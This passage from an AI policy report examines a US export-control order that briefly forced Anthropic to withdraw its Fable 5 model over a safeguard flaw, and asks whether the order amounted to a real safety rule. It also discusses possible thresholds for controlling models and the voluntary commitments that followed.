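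This makes the case a poor basis for predicting how often the government will use export law against AI developers, but it does illustrate what the government can do. Whatever Lutnick's motives, a single letter made a company valued at more than $900 billion withdraw its main new product on a Friday evening. If the quarrel did influence the decision, that is another reason to worry about a power with so few checks.

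### Binding, but not much of a rule

The order met all four tests of a binding rule, at least for the 18 days it lasted. Its legal force was open to question, but Anthropic complied and no court suspended it. It carried ECRA's usual penalties. It changed Anthropic's behavior within hours and led to a new safeguard, even though the company publicly called the order disproportionate.

The order also fits part of this report's definition of a frontier AI safety rule, since it made a developer withhold a frontier model because of a severe risk. But people normally expect a safety rule to set out in advance what developers must do, and this order set no standard that another company could follow. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government already tests frontier models but has never published which results would lead to which restrictions.

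Hoefer describes two ways the government could decide when to control a model. It could act only when a model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. Or it could act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too, on the grounds that nobody can take an ability back once it spreads. Neither fits what happened very well. If Anthropic's tests were right, the flaw gave attackers nothing new, so under the first approach the government should have left Fable 5 alone. Under the second, it should also have acted against the other models that could do the same things.

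There was also no agreed way to measure how serious a safeguard flaw was. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, one source said that a shared way of judging such flaws might have avoided the export controls altogether. Anthropic has since started drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a flaw on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. This would be useful, but it is a voluntary industry project and does not bind the government.

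With chips, BIS published a rule about six weeks after its August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD, setting numerical limits that applied to every exporter. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions. BIS could have done the same after its letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds for the models that worry it. Instead, in November, BIS removed its only published control on model weights.

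Anthropic had no further legal duty under the order once the department lifted it. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, report serious flaws quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could do more for safety than the order did, but they are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic. The company also called again for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

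Export law could also become less effective at restricting models within the United States. American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that before the controls were lifted, the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If developers learn to sort users this way, the next letter could cut off a dangerous model abroad but leave it available to everyone in the United States.
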